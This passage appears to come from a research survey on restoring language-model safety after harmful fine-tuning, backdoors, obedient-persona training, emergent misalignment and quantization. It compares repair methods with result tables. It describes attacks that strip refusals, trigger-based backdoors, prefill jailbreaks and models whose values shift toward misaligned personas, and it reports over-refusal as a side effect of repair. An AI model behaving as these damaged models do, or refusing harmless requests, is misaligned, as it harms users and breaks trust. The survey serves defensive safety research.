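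Step 4 uses H, the curvature of the loss, which Bach and colleagues' repair also uses. When the method removes a change δᵢ, it shifts the other weights by

−(δᵢ / [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ) × (column i of H⁻¹).

The simplest example is two weights that always receive the same input. If the method subtracts 0.03 from one, adding 0.03 to the other leaves the output unchanged. H measures how far other weights can compensate for the removed change in this way.

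Wu and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on three tasks. The table shows the task score and the percentage of safe answers to plain harmful requests and to jailbreaks. The aligned checkpoint safely answered 99.9% of plain harmful requests and 83.0% of jailbreaks.

| Task | Plain requests, fine-tuned | RESTA | IRR | Jailbreaks, fine-tuned | RESTA | IRR | Task score, fine-tuned | RESTA | IRR |
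|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 80.1 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 35.3 | 77.0 | 79.7 | 43.1 | 41.9 | 42.9 |
| Code | 70.0 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 27.4 | 78.6 | 81.1 | 19.0 | 14.9 | 19.0 |
| Chinese | 90.1 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 56.2 | 88.9 | 85.3 | 36.9 | 33.0 | 37.1 |

IRR made the models about as safe as RESTA did, but with almost no loss of task performance. The jailbreak results are especially encouraging because they show that the repair improved safety on more than plainly worded requests.

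The method works mainly because of how it selects which changes to remove. Removing randomly chosen changes instead made the models lose much more skill for the same gain in safety. Selecting by Fisher score alone, without considering the conflict in sign, also made the results considerably worse. Leaving out the final adjustment made a fairly small difference.

The main practical difficulty is deciding how much to remove. Wu and colleagues removed 60% of the conflicting changes for maths, 10% for code and 80% for Chinese, and they give no rule for predicting the right figure. If about half of all changes conflict with the vector, as they would by chance, the maths figure amounts to nearly a third of the model's weights.

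### Deleting weights without replacing them

*Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) needs no aligned weights. It runs 2,000 harmful questions with harmful answers through the compromised model, scores every weight with Wanda, and sets the highest-scoring weights to zero. This takes a single pass and no training. The stated share of weights removed is 20%, or 5% for maths, but the paper's main results match those it lists for 10%.

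The researchers aligned Llama 2 7B themselves, then fine-tuned it to classify film reviews. Averaged over training data that was 0–50% harmful, Antidote reduced harmful answers from 73.5% to 60.9%, and accuracy fell from 95.0% to 93.1%. The researchers' own alignment was weak, which makes this result look worse than it is. In one maths experiment, they fine-tuned so gently that the model hardly learned the task, and it still answered 52.8% of harmful requests. The aligned model's rate before fine-tuning was probably close to that. Normal fine-tuning on the same data raised the rate to 77.8%. Antidote lowered it to 65.3%, reversing about half of the increase, but the maths score fell from 21.9% to 16.1%.

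Deleting more weights makes the model safer but soon lowers its accuracy on the task. For the film-review task, deleting 15% reduced harmful answers to 58.9% and accuracy to 91.1%. Deleting 25% reduced harmful answers only slightly further, to 57.0%, but lowered accuracy to 80.1%.

Antidote also may not single out harmful weights. After the repair, 67.4% of answers were harmful when the weights were chosen with harmful data, and 68.5% when they were chosen with harmless task data. The Wanda score is high for any large weight that receives large inputs, and Antidote has no equivalent of Wei and colleagues' subtraction. Its advantage is that its results depend less on how the model was fine-tuned than those of the defences it was compared with. When Huang and colleagues lengthened the maths training from 10 passes through the data to 40, harmful answers after the repair fell slightly, from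 66.6% to 63.6%.

### Evidence that safety depends on few neurons

*Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that a small set of neurons can account for safe behaviour. The researchers applied ordinary instruction tuning to Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, followed by preference training for safety. Both stages only rescaled activations, so each neuron kept its meaning. The researchers then ranked the neurons by how much their activations differed between the two stages.

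They then ran both versions of a model side by side. Before the less safe version produced each token, they overwrote the activations of the top-ranked neurons with those from the safer version. Overwriting the activations of about 20,000 neurons, or 2.9–5.7% of the total, recovered over 90% of the preference-trained model's safety. Doing the same with an equal number of random neurons, spread over the same layers, had no effect. When the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, the top-ranked neurons overlapped by more than 95%.

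Two later studies support this from the opposite side, by switching neurons off:

- In *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), switching off safety neurons raised the rate of misaligned answers by 13.3% on average, while switching off random ones lowered it by 2.2%.
- In *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), doing the same to Qwen3-8B raised its average ASR across several languages by 25.9%.
The selection also seems fairly stable. *NeST* (2026) found that more than 90% of the selected neurons stayed the same in most models when the harmful prompts came from another dataset. Repeating the selection with new random seeds gave less agreement for Qwen 2.5 and Phi, at 63–74%.

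Chen and colleagues found that many of these neurons also matter for helpfulness, but with different activations. Giving the shared neurons the activations that suit helpfulness made the safe models more helpful and less safe, and giving them the activations that suit safety had the opposite effect. In *When Thinking Backfires*, switching off safety neurons also cut maths accuracy by 18.2%, compared with 7.3% for random neurons. Repairing such neurons may therefore weaken other abilities, even if the repair targets exactly the right ones.

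Safety does not have to be so concentrated in a few neurons. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that made it much harder to break four models by switching off their safety neurons.

### Why protecting these weights does not protect safety

Wei and colleagues tried to preserve safety during fine-tuning by freezing the weights that seemed to carry it, but fine-tuning on harmful examples still removed the models' refusals. Freezing helped only when they used just ten training examples and froze more than half of the selected weights. They suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues froze the early layers, the damage moved to later layers.

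This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' result. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal is stronger than its answering signal, and that in the aligned model these signals are 1.0 and 0.4. Freezing the weights that produce the refusal signal keeps it at 1.0, but fine-tuning can change other weights and raise the answering signal to 1.5, so the model answers. The model would refuse again if the refusal signal were forced up to 2.0 or if the changes that raised the answering signal were undone. Copying back the original values of the frozen weights would do nothing, because those weights never changed.

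Chen and colleagues set the neurons' activations directly, regardless of what the rest of the model feeds into them. Copying weights is a weaker intervention because a restored weight still acts on whatever input the altered model gives it. Chen and colleagues also started from models that had not yet had safety training, so their experiment shows what these neurons can do but not how fine-tuning damages them.

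A repair is therefore more likely to work if it searches the whole model for damage, not just the weights that served safety beforehand. Partial rollback does this by recalculating the slopes on the compromised model in every round, so it can reset a bypass as well as an original safety weight. NLSR looks for its safety region in the strengthened model, so it could miss a bypass elsewhere, although its stronger weights may compensate. IRR's Fisher scores also come from the undamaged model. When Wu and colleagues mixed 1,000 harmful examples into maths training, they added a version of IRR that keeps removing changes after the conflicting ones run out. All this fits the bypass explanation, but nobody has tested these repairs on a model whose safety weights were frozen during the damage.

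### What each method has to trust

The methods differ more in what they require than in how they work. The times are for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and exclude preparatory training, such as making the unsafe copy that IRR needs.

| Method | Weights required | Data required | Weights changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial rollback | Aligned checkpoint | 256 harmful prompts, plus a task test | Up to 0.2% of candidates per round | About 47 minutes |
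| NLSR | LoRA weights before and after preference training | Safety examples | 20% of LoRA weights in about half the layers | About 3 minutes |
| IRR | Aligned checkpoint and an unsafe copy | 1,000 harmful questions with harmful answers and refusals, plus task examples | 10–80% of conflicting changes | 1–4 minutes after LoRA, 4–14 after full fine-tuning |
| Antidote | None beyond the compromised model | 2,000 harmful questions with harmful answers | About 10%, set to zero | About 2 minutes |

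IRR restores weights from before fine-tuning, which are the same as the aligned checkpoint's weights. NLSR's requirement is the hardest to meet, because it needs the version from before preference training, and developers who publish an aligned model often don't publish that version.

None of the three papers that use aligned weights compares its method with simply averaging the aligned and fine-tuned models, so it is unclear how much searching for particular weights adds. The case for searching is strongest when the training data contained harmful examples, because partial rollback kept nearly all of the task skill in those models and nobody has shown that averaging can do the same.

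Antidote is the only one of the four methods that still works if the aligned checkpoint is gone. Its data is also easy to trust, since the repairer only has to recognise that the answers are harmful and needs no examples of good behaviour. But Antidote can only delete weights. This removes the harmful changes along with whatever the model had stored in those weights before fine-tuning, which the method can't restore.

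## How much new safety training does a model need?

Deleting weights can weaken harmful behaviour, but it can't teach a model to refuse again. Further training on safe answers can do that, and it doesn't require a copy of the model from before its safety degraded. Researchers disagree about how many answers are needed. SafeChain used tens of thousands, while the most extreme recent claim is that a single answer is enough.

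### Repair with a single refusal

Zhang and colleagues made that claim in *Safety at One Shot* (ICLR 2026). They trained badly damaged models on one example, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the model declines. They trained for ten epochs. With one example, each epoch is a single training step, so the repair takes ten steps and a minute or two of GPU time.

Zhang and colleagues selected the example from their 256 candidate refusals by solving two problems, one inside the other. Let θ₀ be the aligned checkpoint and θ* the compromised model. Let w be a list with a 1 for each candidate they select and a 0 for each one they leave out. The inner problem is ordinary fine-tuning: start from θ*, train on the selected examples, and call the result θ(w). The outer problem is to find the w that minimises

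E_harm[KL(θ₀ ‖ θ(w))] + E_task[KL(θ* ‖ θ(w))] + λ‖w‖².

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one model's predictions are from another's. E_harm is an average over harmful requests, and E_task is an average over task prompts. The first term is small when the repaired model responds to harmful requests as the aligned checkpoint did, and the second is small when it still does the task as the fine-tuned model did. The last term is constant when w contains exactly one 1, so it matters only if the search lets the entries of w take values between 0 and 1.

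The next table gives the percentage of HEx-PHI requests that each model answered harmfully. The aligned checkpoints scored 1.5% (Llama), 23.6% (Mistral) and 12.1% (Qwen).

| Training that caused the damage | Llama 3.1 8B, damaged | Repaired | Mistral 7B, damaged | Repaired | Qwen 2.5 7B, damaged | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5 | 0.0 | 98.5 | 16.4 | 98.8 | 10.0 |
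| 1,000 harmful examples | 99.4 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 17.0 | 100.0 | 10.6 |
| A new identity as an "absolutely obedient" agent | 84.5 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 15.5 | 90.3 | 9.7 |
| A backdoor, tested with its trigger | 92.7 | 0.0 | 82.4 | 18.2 | 92.7 | 10.6 |
| Database queries plus 100 harmful examples | 96.7 | 0.0 | 98.2 | 17.0 | 99.4 | 10.3 |

Every repaired model was slightly safer than its aligned checkpoint, and no task score fell by more than 0.3 points. The repair worked even when the harmful data contained the same security question with a harmful answer. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which outsiders can fine-tune only through OpenAI's service. The service requires at least ten examples, so the researchers used ten, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 96.4% to 0.0%.

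They also compared their repair with other methods, on a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned to write database queries:

| Method | Harmful answers (%) | Database score | Extra GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 15.4 | 99.4 | – |
| Antidote | 10.8 | 92.5 | 0.04 |
| Partial rollback | 2.1 | 96.8 | 1.33 |
| One refusal | 0.0 | 99.4 | 0.02 |

STAR-DSS, the only other method to reach zero, works during fine-tuning instead of afterwards and added 2.45 GPU hours. The damage here was mild, so the comparison doesn't show how the methods would rank on a model that answers nearly every harmful request. Partial rollback did well on such models in its own tests.

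### Why one example could be enough

Each training step moves the weights along a gradient, the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Zhang and colleagues argue that refusals on different subjects produce nearly the same gradient, so one of them can stand in for the rest. To show this, they used singular value decomposition, as LSSF does, to split the gradient in each weight matrix into directions with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The share of the gradient that lies in the k strongest directions is

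(σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_r²),

where r is the number of directions in total. With k = 20, the share was 0.86 for Llama 2, 0.92 for Llama 3.1, 0.94 for Mistral and 0.95 for Qwen. They call such a gradient low-rank.

This is partly because the example is short. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum with one term per token, and each term has a single direction, so a short conversation can't produce many directions, whatever its subject. The researchers report these shares only for refusals, so it's unclear whether the shares for a short answer about cooking would be any different.

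They also compared the directions from one refusal with those from the average gradient of all 256. For three general refusals, the overlap was between 0.75 and 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an average over 256 examples probably contains many directions, and a small set of directions fits easily inside a large one.

An intervention provides better support. The researchers kept only the k strongest directions of the gradient and changed the weights along those alone:

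repaired weights = compromised weights − αη(σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ_k u_k v_kᵀ).

Here uᵢ and vᵢ describe direction i, η is the learning rate, and α sets the strength of the correction. The main text reports that 20 directions restore safety to its original level, while an appendix reports that refusals nearly match the original at 50. Both numbers are a tiny fraction of the thousands of directions in each matrix.

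The low rank could also explain the speed of the repair. Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed to bring the loss within ε of its minimum is at most on the order of

r · (ℓ/μ) · log(initial gap / ε),

where r now measures how many directions the loss curves in, ℓ is the sharpest curvature, and μ describes how steep the loss remains away from its minimum. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula. Their experiments agree with it, since Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten epochs. However, the theorem is about the loss on the refusal used for training. It says nothing about whether the model will refuse other requests, which is the surprising part of the result.

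The shallow account of safety training fits that part better. If refusing depends mostly on the first few tokens of an answer, and the model still recognises harm, ten training steps that make the model more likely to open with a refusal could be enough. The wording of the example also matters, which a shared gradient direction alone would not predict. On a Llama 2 model that answered 95.2% of harmful requests, three general refusals reduced that share to 0.0–0.3%. A refusal to write malware reduced it only to 16.4%, and a refusal to give personal financial advice to 15.2%.

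### The missing test for over-refusal

In one of the successful examples, which Zhang and colleagues took from a public dataset, the user says "Tell me something bad" and the model replies that it doesn't understand the question, which isn't a proper refusal. Training on this example also reduced Llama 3.1's ASR from 95.5% to 0.0%. The model can't have learned from it which requests are harmful, so it may have learned to avoid answering users more readily.

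That makes over-refusal the most important side effect to check, but the study has no benchmark for it. Repaired models kept their scores on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended tasks, so they still answer ordinary questions. But when the strength α was above 1.2, the model rejected harmless requests often enough to lower its task score, and when α was below 0.8, it remained unsafe. The safe range is narrow, roughly 1.0 to 1.2. A test such as XSTest would show whether the standard ten-step repair already makes the model refuse too many harmless requests that sound alarming.

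One refusal example was enough to restore safety in three models trained on database queries and harmful examples. Adding more refusals improved safety only slightly, while the database score began to drop noticeably.

The method's dependence on the aligned checkpoint, θ₀, hardly matters in practice. The selection formula compares each candidate repair with θ₀, but the same security question worked for every model family in the main experiments, so another repairer can copy it. Examples written by Mistral, Qwen or GPT-4.1 worked nearly as well as those written by Llama. On the Llama models, the attack success rate (ASR) after repair was never above 0.9%. The repairer therefore has to trust only the security question, which is one sentence long and can be checked by reading it.

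### When hundreds of examples repaired less

Zhang and colleagues had much less encouraging results in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*. They deliberately damaged four aligned models with six training methods, then tried to repair two of them, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with the same six methods.

Four of the methods (LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA and IA3) train the model to imitate given answers. QLoRA is a variant of LoRA that keeps the frozen weights in 4-bit form to save memory. AdaLoRA, another variant, gives more capacity to the weight matrices that seem to need it. IA3 learns only a few factors that scale the model's activations up or down.

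The other two methods use pairs of answers to the same request, one better than the other. In direct preference optimisation, or DPO, the loss for a pair is

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] ).

Here y⁺ is the better answer and y⁻ the worse one, π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. If training doubles the first probability and halves the second, the difference inside the brackets rises from 0 to β log 4. DPO never requires the model to copy either answer. ORPO, the sixth method, uses a similar comparison but adds a term that does reward copying the better answer. (Researchers call π₀ the "reference model", but in a repair it is the compromised model, so nobody has to trust it.)

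The test consisted of 1,900 unsafe questions, and three judge models voted on each answer. Before any damage, Llama answered 35% of them unsafely and Gemma 2%. ORPO did the most harm on average, raising these figures to 76% and 80%. None of the other five methods raised Gemma's figure above 23%.

The researchers repaired the models by training them for five epochs on 950 answer pairs from one public safety dataset or, separately, 500 pairs from another. DPO repaired Llama best, except when LoRA or QLoRA had caused the damage, but it also reduced utility the most. The other methods often repaired Llama only partly. With the smaller dataset, none of the four imitation methods lowered the share of unsafe answers by more than 20 percentage points in Llama models damaged by LoRA or its variants. One LoRA repair with this dataset cut Llama's average score on general benchmarks from 77.5 to 55.8.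 The researchers attribute the drop to answers in the wrong format, so the model may have kept more knowledge than the score reflects.

Repair could make a model less safe. When the original attack had done little damage to Gemma, training it further with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO on the public safety data raised its share of unsafe answers. The same occasionally happened to Llama models that IA3 or DPO had damaged only slightly.

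### Why the two studies disagree

The content of the safe answers probably helps explain the difference. The severity of the damage doesn't explain it, because the single refusal also repaired models trained on 1,000 harmful examples. That single example pairs a clear request for something forbidden with a short refusal. In the public datasets, the better answer only has to be less harmful than the worse one, so it may be evasive, partly helpful or still somewhat unsafe. A model that imitates such answers doesn't learn a consistent way to refuse. If it already refuses more reliably than the people or models who wrote the data, imitation could make it refuse less reliably, which would explain what happened to Gemma. It would also explain why DPO did better, since DPO teaches the model which answer is preferable without having it copy either.

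One experiment in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* supports this explanation. The researchers took the 390 questions they had used to damage Llama and swapped which answers were preferred, so that the model learned explicit refusals. Of the three datasets tested, this one repaired the model best. It isn't a clean test, because the same questions had caused the damage.

The amount of training differs too. Five epochs on 950 pairs show the model 4,750 examples, compared with ten in the one-refusal repair. With more steps, the model is more likely to pick up the dataset's style and lose skills the dataset doesn't cover. Zhang, He and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they added more refusals to their single example.

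The tests aren't comparable either, since the undamaged Llama scored 35% in this study and 1.5% in the other. The 1,900 questions include requests for legal, financial and medical advice, where it's less obvious what a safe answer looks like. A useful experiment would train these damaged models on the single refusal, then test them on the same 1,900 questions and on harmless ones. Until someone does that, the best advice is to choose a few clear refusals over a large collection of loosely ranked answers, and to measure over-refusal afterwards. Repeated damage and repair also gradually made Llama less useful and harder to repair, which matters to anyone who expects further attacks.

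### Correct answers for a model with changed values

Ordinary correct answers are the obvious replacement for refusals, which are the wrong training material for repairing emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a model needs surprisingly few correct answers.

A team at OpenAI started with a GPT-4o model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, as in Betley and colleagues' experiment. They then trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers to 44 general questions were misaligned, which amounted to a single ambiguous answer. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, although it is unrelated to code, with 0.5% of answers misaligned after the same number of steps.

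The researchers explain both the damage and the repair through personas, the kinds of speaker that a model learns to imitate in pre-training. They compared models before and after the bad training using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into separate features. The feature with the strongest control over misalignment normally becomes active on quotations from morally questionable characters. A model imitating such a character is more likely to write bad code, so training on bad code can strengthen the whole character as well as the coding habit. Training on correct answers, on any subject, would then weaken the character again.

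If this is right, a repair on a different subject should stop the broad misbehaviour but leave some of the original habit. As expected, the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Similarly, with merging, the bad advice outlasted the general misalignment. In a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues warn that their result applies to this type of misalignment and doesn't mean light training can fix every type.

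They also repeated the bad training on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse. It became about as misaligned as the standard version, which is further evidence that changed values and lost refusals are separate faults.

The original model, undamaged GPT-4o, wrote both the correct and the incorrect answers, so the repair relied on an aligned model's outputs. Anyone without access to such a model would need another source of correct answers.

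### Does the subject of the repair data matter?

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested many more combinations of damage and repair. They built 12 datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising). Every dataset had 4,100 training prompts, each with a good and a bad answer. They damaged a model with the bad answers from one dataset, then repaired it with the good answers from the same dataset or another. This gave 144 combinations for each of three models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters. They tested the resulting models on 240 prompts covering 29 subjects.

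In most combinations, the repair brought misalignment close to zero. The choice of repair data made little difference, even when it shared neither subject nor task with the bad data. The damage spread easily from medicine to finance or sport when the task stayed the same, but less easily when the task changed from tutoring to criticism. A test for remaining damage should therefore vary the task as well as the subject. It should also include open-ended questions, because prompts that left more room for a plausible but harmful answer produced more misalignment.

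The grid shows that repair data can come from almost anywhere, but it doesn't show that a small amount is enough. Each repair used 4,100 examples, as many as the damage. The scoring also hides one possible side effect. Askin and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent, and they left refusals out of the calculation. A repaired model that declined many of the harmless prompts could still get a good score. (Training on an aligned teacher's outputs also worked, without any examples chosen for safety.)

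General questions would probably also miss conditional misalignment, where a model misbehaves only when the prompt resembles its bad training data.

### Forty examples, until the lengths matched

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a reason to be careful with claims about very small repair sets. They trained Qwen 2.5 14B in alternating rounds on risky and safe financial advice, using 6,000 questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. Every 25 training steps, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each, and a judge model scored the answers.

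At first, the repair seemed almost instant and lasting. Misalignment dropped sharply after training on about 40 safe answers, and it stayed low when the researchers resumed training on risky advice.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they rewrote the dataset so that the two kinds had similar lengths, the repaired model lost its immunity, and risky advice could misalign it again. They also conclude that the rapid repair largely disappeared, but their results are less clear here, since they still describe the model as realigning soon after the change. They tested one model and give the main results as graphs, without stating how many examples the repair took once the lengths matched.

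Length could have this effect in at least two ways. A long answer contains more tokens, so 40 long answers provide more training than 40 short ones. The model could also learn to associate a long, careful style with safe content, and short risky answers might then do little to change what it writes in that style. Neither explanation has been tested directly. The study doesn't refute the GPT-4o result, which used a different model and different data, but it does mean that an experiment on small repair sets should match the lengths of good and bad answers before attributing the effect to their content.

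Rao and colleagues' models showed no strong sign of damage on StrongREJECT's harmful requests, even when they were clearly misaligned on harmless questions. This is what one would expect if the models' values had changed.

### How good the answers have to be

Correct answers written by people may be less suitable for safety training than they seem. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained aligned Qwen models on answers to chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, but the most upvoted ones also caused some. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on harmless text written by people, the model became slightly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten steps.

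Neither result comes from repairing a damaged model, where the effect could differ. The effect may arise because people write in a style far from the model's own, so training it to imitate them disturbs other behaviour. If so, answers from a well-behaved model would be better for repair than good answers from the internet.

A repair set may also contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues trained undamaged GPT-4o on 6,000 answers and varied the share that were bad. Misalignment became visible when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. The feature linked to toxic characters was already more active when only 5% of the answers were bad, even though the behavioural test still showed no misalignment. A careful repairer would therefore check the data rather than rely on the final test to reveal a problem.

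### The cost for reasoning models

Safety training tends to reduce capability more in models that write out long chains of reasoning. *Safety Tax* (2025) studied the usual practice of training a model to reason and then training it to be safe. Learning to reason better made the model less safe. Safety training then restored safety but weakened reasoning, a loss the paper calls the safety tax.

*SAVeR²* (2026) gives a formal definition. If J(θ₀) is the model's reasoning score before safety training and J(θ) its score afterwards, the change is

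Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀),

and the tax is the size of the drop when Δ is negative. By this measure, SafeChain's tax on the R1 Llama model was 25 points in maths.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls the tax inevitable, citing the *Safety Tax* experiments, in which the safety dataset that made the model safer of the two also did more harm to its general abilities. "Inevitable" seems too strong, since SafeReAct lowered the same R1 Llama model's score by only one point while making it safer than SafeChain did. SafeReAct helps protect the model's reasoning by penalizing changes to its hidden states on reasoning problems, a safeguard that plain training on safe answers lacks.

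Other attempts to reduce the safety tax change either the data or the training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several. One uses safety examples with shorter chains of thought, which gives a better balance between safety and reasoning. Another freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning during safety training. This could fail as freezing safety weights did, if changes to the other weights still damage reasoning.

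SAVeR² first teaches the model to reason about safety from examples, then selects training problems of moderate difficulty, and finally rewards the model for results that can be checked automatically. The last stage may disturb the model's reasoning less than imitating examples does, because the model practises on its own working instead of copying someone else's.

Another option is model merging, which here would mean averaging the retrained model with the version from just before the safety training, and choosing the mixture by testing both safety and reasoning. According to the survey, an earlier study by Lin and colleagues found that preference training weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering in models without long reasoning. Merging reduced these losses more than the other remedies they tried, though a slight loss remained.

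A very small repair might avoid most of the loss in reasoning ability, since ten training steps are unlikely to change much about how a model reasons. Nobody has yet shown this. Zhang, He and colleagues tested only ordinary chat models, which answer without reasoning at length.

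## What changes when the damage came from quantization, pruning or merging?

Quantization, pruning and merging can weaken safety without any harmful training data, so a repair does not have to undo harmful learning. After quantization or pruning, the undamaged original usually still exists. It is too large for the phone or server that has to run the model, but it can run briefly on a bigger machine to supply answers, measurements or weight values for the repair. A merged model has several originals, so someone has to choose which to use as the reference for the repair.

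### How rounding can flip a refusal

Quantization replaces each weight w with

Q(w) = s × round((w − z)/s) + z,

where s is the gap between neighbouring allowed values and z is an offset. With 4 bits, each weight can take only sixteen values.

Take a toy model that multiplies four weights by four inputs, adds up the results, and refuses if the total is above zero. Suppose a harmful request makes every input 1, and the allowed values are multiples of 0.1. Then the totals are

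before rounding: 0.34 + 0.13 − 0.26 − 0.17 = 0.04

after rounding: 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.1.

Rounding changed no weight by more than 0.04, but the model now answers the request. It still refuses a more blatant request, which triples the first input, because the total is 0.72 before rounding and 0.5 after. Rounding can also cause new refusals. Weights of 0.26, 0.17, −0.34 and −0.13 add up to −0.04, but their rounded versions add up to 0.1, so a model with these weights starts refusing a request it used to answer.

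Quantization can make a model more or less safe. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Ege Kaya rounded three small chat models to 4 bits. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts before rounding and 34.8% after, though it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. Qwen 2.5 3B became less safe under a prefill attack, in which Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. The model went on to write harmful content 18.0% of the time before rounding and 24.2% after. Qwen3 4B showed no significant change, and neither did any of the three models at 8 bits.

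Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with other errors of the same overall size. Shuffled errors and random noise moved the models by up to several points in either direction, but the average change was close to zero, which fits Peng and colleagues' safety basin. Reversing the sign of every real error reversed the estimated change in behaviour, and halving the errors roughly halved it. The damage therefore depends on which weights move up and which move down, and another way of rounding to about the same number of bits can avoid it. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format for running models on ordinary computers, did not significantly change either Llama or Qwen 2.5. Because the original model is still available, the easiest repair is to round it again in a different format and repeat the safety test.

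### How much safety quantization costs

Measured losses from quantization range from nothing to most of a model's refusals. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) covers eleven 4-bit models made with AWQ or GPTQ, two standard methods. Seven refused 12 to 68 percentage points less often, while their text-quality scores looked acceptable. The worst was a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, which scored higher than the original on one quality measure. An audit by Kadadekar, which Kaya cites, found changes of up to 57 points with AWQ, GPTQ and some 2- and 3-bit formats, but at most 3 points with Q4_K_M.

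The effect of quantization on safety may also depend on model size. *MOMAT* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested two Llama 2 models with weights stored in 4 bits and activations in 8. The attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench rose from 28.1% to 32.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model and fell from 9.0% to 8.3% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but a trend would matter because phones and other small devices need smaller models.

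*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured safety at four bit widths. AWQ only rounds the weights, while the other three standard methods also train the model, in this case on ordinary conversation. AQLM fine-tunes it after rounding, LLM-QAT trains all the weights with the rounding in place, and QLoRA trains only LoRA matrices. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that Llama 2 7B answered harmfully. At full precision, the figure was 0.3%. The last column shows the results of the researchers' own repair method.

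| Bits per weight | AWQ | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA | Q-resafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.5 | 17.1 | 15.1 | 41.7 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 17.4 | 18.5 | 16.9 | 42.3 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 29.5 | 28.6 | 25.4 | 67.3 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 38.6 | 40.1 | 36.9 | 82.0 | 12.4 |

For the three quantization methods that involve training, going from 8 bits to 4 makes almost no difference to the damage. Most of the damage at those widths therefore probably comes from the training, as it does when a model is fine-tuned on harmless data. Below 4 bits, rounding clearly adds to it. Training also makes these methods vulnerable to harmful data. When Chen and colleagues replaced the ordinary conversations with ten harmful examples, the 4-bit figures for these methods rose to 71–85%.

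The paper also reports a much higher ASR for 4-bit AWQ, 42.4%, but that figure comes from a test with altered sampling settings, under which the full-precision model already answered 18–30% of the requests harmfully.

A refusal test in English can miss some of the safety loss from quantization. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), GPTQ lowered one model's safety score by 0.1 points on English prompts, 6.8 on Korean and 9.1 on Arabic. *Jagged Robustness* found that refusals, instruction-following and willingness to go along with deceptive prompts worsened independently, and that deception was more sensitive to quantization than refusal.

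### Repairing a quantized model with the original's answers

Q-resafe treats the full-precision model as a teacher:

1. Give the same prompts to the full-precision model and the quantized one. For each prompt, label the full-precision answer as the better of the pair and the quantized answer as the worse.
2. Use the SNIP score to rank the quantized model's weights by their effect on the loss, and select the top 60%. Repeat the ranking every 1,000 steps, because the important weights change during training.
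3. Train LoRA matrices on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), updating only the entries that correspond to the selected weights.
4. Round the learned change to the same low-precision format and add it to the quantized weights.

The data takes little work to produce because nobody has to judge the answers. Without that check, any harmful answer from the full-precision model is still treated as the better one, so the repaired model learns its faults too. If the full-precision model is no longer available, Chen and colleagues suggest using another well-aligned model as the teacher.

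The next table shows the effect of changing the share of weights that training could update in a 4-bit Llama 2 7B. MT-Bench is scored out of 10.

| Weights updated | Harmful answers (%) | GPU hours | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6 | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 40% | 5.5 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 13.9 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| None (no repair) | 42.2 | – | 6.4 |

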